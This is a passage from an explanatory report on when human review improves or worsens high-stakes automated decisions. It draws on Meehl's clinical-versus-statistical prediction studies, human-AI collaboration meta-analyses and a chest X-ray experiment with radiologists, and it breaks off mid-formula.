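# When human judgement improves high-stakes automated decisions and when it makes them worse

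## What people and machines each bring to a decision

Automated decision-making is the use of a machine to make all or part of a decision that a person would otherwise make. Here, "machine" means any rule, statistical model, control system or AI model that produces a prediction, a recommendation or an action. This includes a points table that a parole clerk adds up by hand, an autopilot and a program that reads X-rays. When a decision could lead to a death, a prison term or a large financial loss, people usually want a human involved. Whether that human improves the outcome depends a good deal on their role.

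There are five ways to divide a decision between a person and a machine. A person may decide alone, like a judge who sets bail without a risk score. A person may decide with machine advice, like a radiologist who looks at the spots a program has marked on a scan and then writes the diagnosis. A person may approve machine decisions, like a loan officer who confirms or rejects what the bank's software proposes. In monitoring, the machine acts without waiting for approval, and the person watches and steps in when something goes wrong, as a pilot does with an autopilot. Finally, a person may have no part in the decision, as when an airbag fires, because there is no time for anyone to approve it. An override is a person's decision to depart from what the machine recommends or does.

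A person can add contextual information, meaning relevant facts about a case that the machine lacks. For example, a pharmacy's software flags a repeat prescription as too early, but the pharmacist knows that the customer flies abroad tomorrow for two months. A person can also be a second check, like a cashier who notices that the till has charged for eleven melons instead of one. People can adapt to situations that nobody planned for, as when a driver obeys a police officer who waves cars through a red light. A person can also be held responsible for a decision. A head teacher who expels a pupil has to face the parents and may lose the job over it.

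People also bring bias, noise, slips and improper motives to a decision. Bias is error that leans the same way across many cases, as when a teacher marks up every essay in neat handwriting. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same or similar cases, as when the teacher gives an essay a B on Monday but would have given it a C on Friday. Slips, such as adding up the marks wrongly, do similar damage. A fixed formula can be as biased as a teacher, but it has no noise of this sort because it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. An improper motive is a reason for deciding that the decision-maker's role forbids, such as a bribe or a stake in the outcome. For example, a driving examiner might pass a candidate because he is a friend's son.

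People who work with a machine can make two more kinds of error. Automation bias is giving the machine's output too much weight, or accepting it without adequate checking, as when a driver follows the satnav onto what is plainly a farm track. Automation neglect is giving the output too little weight, as when a driver ignores a correct warning of a traffic jam on a road he thinks he knows.

### Meehl's question

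In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, asked which of two ways of combining facts about a person gives better predictions. The facts might include test scores, a criminal record and notes from an interview. In the clinical method, a term Meehl used for any profession, someone combines the facts by thinking them over. In the statistical or mechanical method, the facts are put into a formula or a table of past rates. The methods differ in how they combine the facts, whatever their source, so a psychiatrist's impression can go into a formula just as an age can.

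The earliest comparison came from Illinois, where the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees in 1928. For each man, he counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of offence and the number of earlier ones, pointed to success or failure. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's figures comparing this count with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists' forecasts of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the count. Their forecasts of failure were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. The psychiatrists could also leave doubtful cases undecided, while the count covered every man.

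A study of 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939 compared two ways of predicting their grades. A clerk used an equation with two inputs, school rank and an aptitude score. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, had those numbers plus further tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. The two methods did about equally well for women (their predictions correlated 0.69 and 0.70 with actual grades), but the equation did better for men, 0.45 against 0.35.

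Meehl found 16 to 20 studies comparing experts' predictions with a formula's, depending on how strictly he counted. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the expert or more so. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) attributes the exception to a statistical error and rescores it as a draw. In 1954 Meehl was cautious about generalising the result because nearly all the studies concerned predictions of success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis.

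*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. The main tally counted a gap as substantial if it was about as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. Mechanical methods were substantially better in 64 studies, clinicians were substantially better in 8, and the other 64 showed no substantial difference. Depending on the analysis, mechanical methods were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. Clinicians' experience made little difference, and they did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

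So a tie was as common as any other result. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because it costs less; Meehl calculated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as a clerk with an equation. Grove and Meehl also point out that in most of the studies clinicians had more information than the formula used, and in none did they have less. Clinicians who knew more and only matched the formula gained little from the extra information.

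In mental health, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 67 studies from 56 years of research and found statistical methods "somewhat" more accurate than clinicians. Of the 48 comparisons in its strictest sample, 52% favoured statistical methods, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinician, as Benjamin Recht reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025).

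The evidence for using formulas is weaker in diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* included only studies in which doctors and rules judged the same patients at the same point, and found that the rules did not consistently miss fewer diagnoses or rule out disease in more patients. One likely reason is that doctors learn things from meeting the patient that the rules don't take into account. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) describe an intensive-care study in which a specialist who had taken a history and examined the patient predicted outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system, which did not have the examination findings. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival to discharge better than doctors did. The advantage that contextual information gives doctors can disappear once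 someone records it in a form the machine can use.

None of this has changed practice much. *Clinicians' practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, a recent survey, found that about 10% of clinicians reported combining the evidence statistically, while 80% reported weighing it by experience and judgement. One possible reason, according to the survey, is that well-tested, easy-to-use models that meet the regulations are unavailable.

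### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best argument for human judgement. Suppose a formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. Then we learn that the professor broke a thigh bone a few days ago and is immobile in a hip cast. The formula doesn't account for casts, so nobody should follow it in this case. Psychologists call this the broken-leg case, and they use the term for any rare fact that justifies overriding a formula. Each such fact is unusual, but there are so many different ones that together they could affect a sizeable share of cases.

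People see too many cases as exceptions that justify overriding a formula. Grove and Meehl show this with simple arithmetic, for predictions that are either right or wrong. Where clinician and formula agree, they score the same, so any difference in their overall accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If the clinician were right in more than half of those cases, the clinician would be more accurate overall. In the studies, clinicians are rarely more accurate, so their departures from the formula cannot, taken together, be right more often than wrong.

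Part of the explanation is selective memory. A clinician remembers the patient the formula would have got wrong but doesn't count the patients it got right. Another part is that most supposed broken legs are less clear-cut than the original example. Anyone can see a hip cast, and everyone agrees on how it affects walking. When a parole board member feels that a prisoner has changed, it is uncertain both whether the prisoner has changed and how that relates to future crime.

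At the University of Oregon, Dawes told his colleagues on the psychology admissions committee that a formula would screen out the weakest applicants. As a test, he secretly passed on to them any rejected applicant who seemed to have a particular strength that grades and test scores had not captured. His colleagues never noticed, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a real chance of a place. The strengths were real but not rare. For every applicant below the formula's cutoff with a special strength, there was one above it with a comparable strength.

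Knowing more about a subject can make people more tempted to override a useful rule. In a baseball experiment that Dawes and colleagues describe, people had to say which of two players had won an annual award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because the novices followed the rule more often, and both groups did worse than the rule alone. This is a clear example of automation neglect, though Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tried the set-up in only a few fields.

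Grove and Meehl concede a gap in the case against overrides. Many disagreements between a clinician and a formula arise because the clinician weighs the same facts differently, or inconsistently from one day to the next, rather than because of a special fact. Overrides based on a special fact, known as broken-leg overrides, might improve decisions even if the other overrides outweigh their benefit in the totals. Banning all overrides would then lose the good ones. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of override. They suggested that clinicians should override occasionally, on clear-cut facts, with a high threshold. A strong feeling of certainty is probably not a good threshold. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, a study of treatment for self-injury, found no association between therapists' confidence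 and whether they were right.

### What scoring by averages settles

Recht thinks statistical rules are more accurate than human judgement "almost by definition" once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average performance.

A method that uses only recorded facts has to give the same prediction to everyone whose recorded facts are identical. A common penalty for forecasts, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the person reoffends, 0 if not). If a share q of such a group reoffends and the method gives each member a probability p, the group's average penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. The best forecast under this score is therefore the group's own rate, and statistical methods are designed to estimate such rates. Under other scoring rules the best forecast may be different, but it will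 still depend only on the rate and the rule.

Noise and bias both make a human judge's forecasts less accurate. If 30% of a group reoffend, forecasting 30% for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.21. A judge who forecasts 10% for half the group and 50% for the other half, without knowing who is more likely to reoffend, has the right average, but the noise raises the error to 0.25. A judge who forecasts 50% for everyone has the same error of 0.25 because of bias.

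This explains a lot, but it doesn't guarantee that a formula will beat a human judge in practice. The proof picks the best rule using outcomes that are already known. A real formula has to estimate the rates from past cases, which may be too few, record the wrong facts, or come from a population that has since changed. Recht acknowledges this and notes that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades after they have lost their accuracy. The proof also assumes that the judge uses only the recorded facts. Someone who knows about the hip cast can split the group further and predict better than its average does. The studies were still worth doing because they tested whether experts manage this in practice, and mostly they don't.

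Averages leave out some of what matters in a decision. Meehl's contest needs a short list of possible outcomes and machine-readable facts, and Recht objects to forcing every decision into that form. A doctor or trial judge may weigh benefits that nobody scores, and the person affected cares about their own case. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues from within statistics that medical researchers treat prediction as a goal in itself when its purpose is to choose a treatment. Suppose a drug is worth giving whenever the chance of illness exceeds 20%. If a model estimates 40% when the true chance is 60%, the error is large but harmless because the patient gets the drug either way. But the patient would wrongly go without the drug if the model estimated 19% when the true chance was 22%, a much smaller error.

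### When a human check reduces errors

The arithmetic of the broken leg also gives a test for any human check on a machine. Suppose the machine errs in a share e of cases. The checker corrects a share c of those errors, and also spoils a share s of the outputs that were correct. The errors that remain are the ones the checker missed, e × (1 − c), plus the new ones, s × (1 − e). The total is lower than e only when

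c × e > s × (1 − e).

In words, the check has to repair more cases than it ruins.

If a machine errs in 5% of 10,000 cases, a checker who corrects 80% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs repairs 400 of the 500 mistakes and creates 190 new ones. Errors fall from 500 to 290, or 2.9% of cases. If the machine errs in only 1% of cases, the same checker repairs 80 of the 100 mistakes but spoils 198 of the 9,900 correct outputs, so errors rise from 100 to 218, or about 2.2%. The checker reduces errors only when the machine's error rate is above s/(s + c), where s is the share of correct outputs spoiled and c is the share of errors corrected. For this checker, that is about 2.4%.

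The rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. If the machine's mistakes are more than about two and a half times as bad as the checker's, even the second check is worth keeping. A hospital might reasonably accept several needless follow-up scans to catch one missed tumour.

The share of a machine's errors that a person catches (c) and the share of its correct outputs that they spoil (s) depend on more than the person. Automation bias lowers c, because a checker who trusts the output stops looking for errors. c is also low when person and machine tend to go wrong on the same cases. Automation neglect raises s, which matters more as machines improve. If a machine errs once in a thousand cases and a checker catches 80% of its errors, the checker does net harm if they spoil more than about one correct output in 1,250.

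## Comparing the person, the machine and the two together

Before giving a person a role in a decision, an organisation can test people alone, the machine alone, and a person and the machine together (the "pair") on cases with known answers. All three need the same cases, because a pair that gets easier cases will look better than it is.

The test compares the scores of the person alone (H), the machine alone (M) and the pair (P), and it can show two kinds of benefit. Augmentation means that the pair does better than the person alone (P > H). Synergy means that the pair does better than both the person alone and the machine alone (P > max(H, M)).

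Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly alone and 80% with a program's help. This is augmentation, because the doctors do better with the program than without it. It is synergy only if the two together also do better than the program alone, so the program has to be tested by itself. If the program scores 75%, the hospital should keep both. If it scores 88%, the doctors are replacing its correct answers with wrong ones more often than they fix its mistakes, and patients would get more accurate diagnoses from the program alone.

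Many researchers don't test the machine alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a running tally of experiments with generative AI, includes 1,955 comparisons between people working alone and people working with AI. Only 171 came with a score for the AI alone. Sometimes all that matters is whether AI helps the person, for instance when the law requires a judge to make the decision. But if the machine could legally do the job alone, a study without that score can't justify adding a person.

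### How the average pair does

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) wrote the best-known summary of three-way tests, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They searched 5,126 papers and found 74 that met their criteria, all published between January 2020 and June 2023. These papers described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes, each a measured difference between a person and machine working together and one of them working alone. In more than 95% of the set-ups, the person saw the machine's output and then made the final decision.

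To pool such different experiments, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. The standard deviation is roughly how far individual participants' scores tend to fall from the average. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the pair scored 2.3 points lower.

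| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, machine stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Same, person stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

Machines usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone. Even so, Vaccaro and colleagues put the average pair slightly ahead of the machine alone, at 0.30, with an interval that just includes zero. Results varied a lot. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, the pair beat both the person and the machine in 140 of 315 comparisons.

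The person and machine together did better on creation tasks, which are open-ended tasks such as writing a summary, than on decision tasks. But only 34 of the effect sizes came from creation tasks, and the interval includes zero. Most of the decisions in this report, such as whether to grant bail, are choices between set options, where the evidence suggests a loss.

Results differed most according to whether the person or the machine performed better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine. That explanation fits the results, but the experiments weren't designed to test it.

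The results improved over time, from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. The newer work on generative AI doesn't show the same improvement. In their 2026 tally, which covers almost entirely different studies, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone (interval −0.52 to −0.18). AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction for this tally, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

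A person and a machine together sometimes do better than either alone, even when the machine is stronger. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People scored 55.5% alone and the chatbot GPT-4o scored 71%, but people who could discuss the questions with GPT-4o did better than either. The paper also reanalysed an older experiment in which people received an AI's answer and explanation but couldn't talk to it. Those people did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation may make it easier to find a machine's mistakes, though the two experiments also differed in tasks and AI models.

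### One task where the pair lost and one where it won

People working with equally accurate machines can perform differently from one task to another. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) asked online workers to label 30 cases each, with about 25 workers in each group. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the machine alone 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was to identify birds from photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the machine alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

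By the earlier test for a human check, the bird-watchers improved the machine's results, because they corrected 17 more answers per 100 than they made wrong. The review-readers made the results worse by a net four answers per 100.

The researchers simulated the machine, scripting its answers so that it made one mistake in 20 ordinary cases and seven mistakes in ten cases of two difficult types. For those ten cases, some participants also got a warning about how often the machine was wrong on that type. The 90% for birds came from people who had these warnings. People who saw the machine's answers without the warnings were worse at telling two species of woodpecker apart than people who had no machine.

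The warnings helped with woodpeckers because someone who doubts the machine can look at the bird again. Rereading a hotel review is less useful, since most people can't tell a fake. People judging the reviews were warned about very short ones and ones with lots of exclamation marks, but they were no more accurate on those reviews than people without the warnings. They could have used the warnings mechanically, because there were only two possible answers and the machine was wrong on seven of the ten reviews with warnings. Someone who reversed its answer on those ten and accepted it on the other 20 would have got 26 out of 30 right (87%) without any skill at spotting fakes.

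Weaker machines don't always make people more accurate. In a third task, labelling satellite images, people scored about 90% alone and the machine scored 73%. Adding the machine made no significant difference to people's overall accuracy.

### Whether participants could learn

People in most of these experiments never found out whether they had been right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after making their choice. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases and no practice, which left participants little chance to learn when the machine was reliable.

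Berger and colleagues then re-estimated synergy with and without feedback, and did the same for the experiments in which the machine also explained its answers. The table gives Hedges' g against the better of the person alone and the machine alone, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
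| Experiments with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

This may be one reason explanations made no difference on average in the original meta-analysis. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and a person who never sees the outcome can't learn which explanations to distrust. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

But the evidence is thin. The intervals for both estimates with feedback include zero, and the estimate for feedback with explanations is based on only 24 effect sizes. The results are also correlational, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others to measure the difference, so experiments with feedback may have done better for other reasons. The direction of the result stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for other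 features of the studies, one at a time.

Feedback doesn't solve the problem by itself. The ten studies that Berger and colleagues count as having feedback include the older experiment that Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed, in which bad advice made people score lower than they did unaided.

A related criticism is that many experiments don't give participants enough information to work out the best answer, even in principle. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 whose researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, only ten gave participants in at least one condition enough information to find the best choice.

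Their main example is an imaginary experiment on booking flights. Participants see a model's prediction of whether a flight will be late, and they lose 50 cents each time they book a late flight or turn down a punctual one. They know the model is right 80% of the time, but not how many flights are late.

Without knowing how common delays are, a participant can't tell whether to follow the model's warning, and a researcher has no grounds for calling either choice automation bias. Suppose the model is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If 10 flights in 100 are late, it flags 8 of them along with 18 of the 90 punctual ones. Most flagged flights are then punctual, so the participant should book them. If 50 in 100 are late, it flags 40 late flights and 10 punctual ones, so the participant should turn flagged flights down.

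Hullman and colleagues also found that some researchers told participants one accuracy figure for the machine, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different. Participants in the bird and review experiment were also told that the machine was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of the cases they saw. Some of what looks like misplaced trust in such experiments may be a reasonable response to wrong information.

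This criticism casts more doubt on why pairs fall short than on whether they do. A well-run experiment can show that a pair scored lower than the machine even if the participants were poorly informed. But better-informed people might have scored higher, so the average loss is a poor guide to what a well-prepared professional could achieve.

### What a fair comparison needs

The test cases should resemble the ones the person and machine will face at work, including the rare ones that do the most damage. A reviewer of an early draft of the 2024 meta-analysis, whose comments appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, objected that average performance doesn't show how well people guard against rare errors, which is the main reason for keeping them in high-stakes work. A short experiment can't measure this. If a machine errs once in a thousand cases, about 97% of participants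 who see 30 random cases won't see an error.

Researchers can add extra machine errors to the test, but then they have to correct for the higher error rate. The checker in the previous section, who catches 80% of errors and spoils 2% of correct answers, more than doubled the errors of a machine that was wrong 1% of the time. In a test where the machine is wrong 27% of the time, the same checker would cut errors to about 7%. Researchers should therefore measure the shares of errors caught and correct answers spoiled, then combine them with the machine's real error rate and how serious each kind of mistake is. This calculation assumes that people are as alert when errors are rare as they are in the test.

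The participants should be the people who would do the job, with the information they would normally have. In the 2026 tally, online workers tended to gain less from AI than other participants, so a test on them may underestimate how much a trained professional would gain. But qualifications don't guarantee a gain, as the radiologists in the next section show.

Participants also need time to learn. They should practise on cases with known outcomes and be told how accurate the machine is on similar cases. Researchers should report the later results separately from the early ones. Such training is easier to provide in a laboratory than in the field, where the outcome is sometimes unknown, as it is for defendants whom a judge keeps in jail.

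The test should also use a realistic workload. If staff will have 20 seconds per case in practice, they should have 20 seconds in the test. According to Berger and colleagues, all 370 effect sizes in the 2024 meta-analysis came from laboratory or online experiments in which people did one task at a time. A doctor with a full waiting room may check a program's output less carefully than a volunteer with nothing else to do.

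Finally, the organisation should run the test with the machine it will actually use, and repeat it for each new version. If a better bird classifier scores 95% alone, the 90% that a person and the old classifier scored together is no longer a reason to keep a person involved, but it isn't a reason to remove them either. People might catch some of the new classifier's mistakes, or they might overrule it when it is right.

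## Combining what the person knows with what the machine predicts

A person can improve on a machine's prediction by knowing something the machine isn't given or, in some cases, by reading the same evidence better. Neither advantage helps much if the person can't combine it with the prediction. Researchers can test separately whether people have such an advantage and whether they can combine it with the prediction.

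To find out whether people know something useful that the machine's prediction leaves out, researchers can take cases that received the same prediction and look at how people judged them without seeing that prediction. Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of pneumonia, and 30 of them turn out to have it. If doctors who hadn't seen the program's output rated those 30 as more likely to be ill than the other 70, the doctors can tell apart patients whom the program can't. To check whether contextual information is the reason, researchers can withhold the patients' notes from some doctors and see whether their judgements get worse.

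Researchers can then show people the prediction and compare their new judgements with the output of a formula that combines the prediction with each person's unaided judgement. If the formula does much better, people are making poor use of the information they have.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran these tests on chest X-rays with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists estimated the probability that each patient had various conditions and said whether to treat or follow up. In the four set-ups, they saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both.

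The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It can help doctors interpret an ambiguous image. For example, a white patch on a lung could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, it is probably pus from pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. The AI, a neural network called CheXpert, had learned from 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image.

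Most participants (159) assessed 60 patients, 15 in each set-up. Another 33 assessed each of their 60 patients in all four set-ups, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier assessment. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated assessments let the researchers see how the AI changed a radiologist's view of a particular patient.

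Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors mostly order further tests for patients whose scans already look suspicious. The researchers therefore asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai to read all of the study's 324 cases, including the patients' histories, and counted a condition as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that standard.

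The main results cover two broad findings: white patches in the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. The table gives the average gap between the probability a radiologist gave for a condition and the standard, which is 1 if the condition is present and 0 if it is absent. A smaller gap is better.

| | Without AI predictions | With AI predictions |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.226 | 0.229 |
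| X-ray and clinical history | 0.217 | 0.221 |

The history reduced the gap by 4%. The AI's predictions made no detectable difference on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, since seeing them brought their probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's. Seeing the predictions also made the radiologists about 4% slower.

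A formula that combined the AI's predictions with the radiologists' unaided judgements was more accurate than the AI alone. It scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI, on a common scale of accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Some of these results depend on the standard used to judge accuracy. The specialists who set the original standard had seen the history, so radiologists who also saw it were more likely to agree with them. When the researchers instead built a standard from participants' readings of the X-ray alone, the history made no detectable difference. The AI also lost its lead when the standard came from participants' readings, and was more accurate than only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. The failure of AI help depends less on the standard. Even under the alternative standard most favourable to it, the AI's predictions reduced the average gap by only about 3%.

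### When the predictions helped

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a condition a probability close to zero, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but harmed those who had been confident, usually correctly, that the condition was absent.

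People who combined the evidence correctly wouldn't show this pattern. They would ignore an uninformative prediction, so extra information couldn't make their decisions worse on average.

Individually, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), a later analysis of radiologists, found larger gains among those who had a more realistic idea of their own accuracy.

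### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, so the odds that a patient has it are 1 to 9. A program reads a patient's X-ray and produces a result that is nine times as common in patients with the condition as in patients without it. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 9, so they become 9 to 9, or a 50% chance.

A radiologist then looks at the same X-ray and sees a worrying shadow. If this impression were independent of the program's evidence and multiplied the odds by 6, the probability would be 86%. ("Independent" means that among patients with the same true diagnosis, knowing the program's result wouldn't help predict the radiologist's impression.) But the program probably reacted to the same shadow. If the radiologist's impression mostly repeats that evidence and should multiply the odds by only 1.5, the probability is 60%, and an answer of 86% would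 count the shadow twice.

Double-counting can even move a judgement in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, and the AI gives this patient a 30% chance of having it. Because 30% is above the average, a radiologist who treated it as independent evidence would raise an estimate of 40% to 62%. But if both estimates rest on the same shadow, the AI's lower figure may be a sign that the shadow is less worrying than it looked, so the radiologist should lower the estimate. In the experiment, radiologists tended to raise their estimates when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, where a perfect reasoner would on average have lowered them.

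Agarwal and colleagues described the radiologists' reasoning with this equation:

log(final odds) = b × log(factor for the AI's prediction) + d × log(radiologist's own odds).

Someone who combines the evidence perfectly has b = d = 1 and adjusts the AI's factor for what they already know. In the version that fitted best, radiologists made no such adjustment, and b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. They wrongly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, and they also gave it too little weight, which is automation neglect. With b at 0.26, a prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 9 multiplied them by only about 1.8.

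Double-counting explains the harm. In 22.5% of readings, a radiologist who took the AI's prediction at face value would have moved the wrong way, and seeing the prediction increased the radiologists' average gap by 0.042. In another 52.4%, they would have moved the right way but too far, and the gap grew by 0.032. In the remaining quarter, they would have moved the right way and not too far, and the gap shrank by 0.095. Automation neglect alone can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who gives the AI too little weight but otherwise reasons correctly still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. A perfect reasoner would also have changed any decision that this radiologist changes.

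Telling radiologists to trust the AI more is therefore a poor remedy by itself, because it would correct the neglect but make the double-counting more harmful. People do come to rely on AI more with time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, found that radiologists in one hospital system at first rejected 30% of the blood clots an AI flagged in patients' lungs, but only 12% by the second year. They agreed with the AI more often, but this doesn't show that they combined the evidence better.

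### Sending each case to the radiologist or the AI

If people combine evidence badly, an organisation can stop asking them to. Delegation means sending each case to the person, the machine or both by a stated rule. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out the best rule for white patches in the lung. For each level of the AI's prediction, they chose whichever option had the lowest total cost:

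cost of a missed diagnosis × expected loss from errors + cost of the radiologist's time.

The expected loss counts a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed diagnosis, in line with the radiologists' own choices. The time cost was $10 a patient.

If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If it costs a great deal, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read every X-ray, this division of cases would reduce errors and save about $4.90 a patient. Radiologists and the AI would rarely work on the same case, but if radiologists could combine the AI's prediction with their own evidence perfectly, many more cases should go to both.

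The researchers calculated this rule from the experiment but didn't test it. Radiologists who knew they were getting only the cases that were difficult for the AI might read them differently. The AI, CheXpert, also dates from 2019. Current AI can read clinical notes as well as images, so radiologists may now have less information that the AI lacks. The exact shares are therefore a poor guide to how a hospital should divide its work today.

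Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out in theory what happens when machines improve but people go on double-counting. The answer depends on overlap, the share of the machine's information that the person already has:

- With little overlap, even a weak machine helps, and the pair does best until the machine is good enough to decide alone.
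- With moderate overlap, a weak machine makes people worse, so it is better to hide its predictions until it improves.
- With heavy overlap, the pair is never the best choice, and decisions should pass straight from the person to the machine.

In this model the machine alone eventually wins at every level of overlap, unless people get better at using it.

### What limits the gain

Even a perfect reasoner gains less when the person and machine make dependent errors, which tend to fall on the same cases. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, put this into a formula. In their model, person and machine each give every possible answer a score. The strengths h (person) and m (machine) measure how clearly the right answer stands out from the noise in those scores. The correlation ρ measures how far the noise in the two sets of scores goes up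 and down together. The best possible combination is as accurate as a single judge of strength r, where

r² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose the person and the machine are each right on 76% of yes-or-no questions (h = m = 1). The best combination is right 84% of the time if ρ is 0, 80% if ρ is 0.4 and 78% if ρ is 0.7. The gain disappears as ρ approaches 1. A person who is less accurate than the machine adds nothing if h equals ρ × m, because r then equals m. If ρ is 0.4, for example, a person who is right 61% of the time adds nothing to a machine that is right 76% of the time.

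Steyvers and colleagues tested the model on distorted photographs, which 145 people and several image classifiers sorted into 16 categories. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, but about 0.7 between two people. A machine can therefore be more useful than a second person, even if it is somewhat less accurate. Person-machine pairs outperformed both human pairs and machine pairs only when the person and the machine were about equally accurate. A statistical model combined the judgements, so these results show what is possible rather than what people achieve when they do the combining themselves. The classifiers, such as AlexNet, are now old.

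Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, asked when a person and a machine together can do better than either alone. They divided cases into types and assumed that the pair's error on each type lies between the person's and the machine's. Under these assumptions, the pair cannot do better than both if one of them is at least as good as the other on every type, or if the person's judgement gets the same weight on every type.

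In the example, a doctor and a program grade the severity of a disease, and the patients are split evenly between two types. The figures are average errors, measured in grades.

| | Doctor | Program | Weight on doctor | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The pair beats the program because the doctor's judgement gets more weight for the patients whom doctors judge better. If the doctor's errors were 1.00 and 0.50 and the program's were 0.35 and 0.65, the averages and weights would stay the same, but the pair's error would be 0.53, higher than the program's.

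In general, let h and m now be the person's and machine's errors on a type of case, and w the weight on the person. If the machine is better on average by an amount G, the pair beats it only when

average w × G < Cov(w, m − h).

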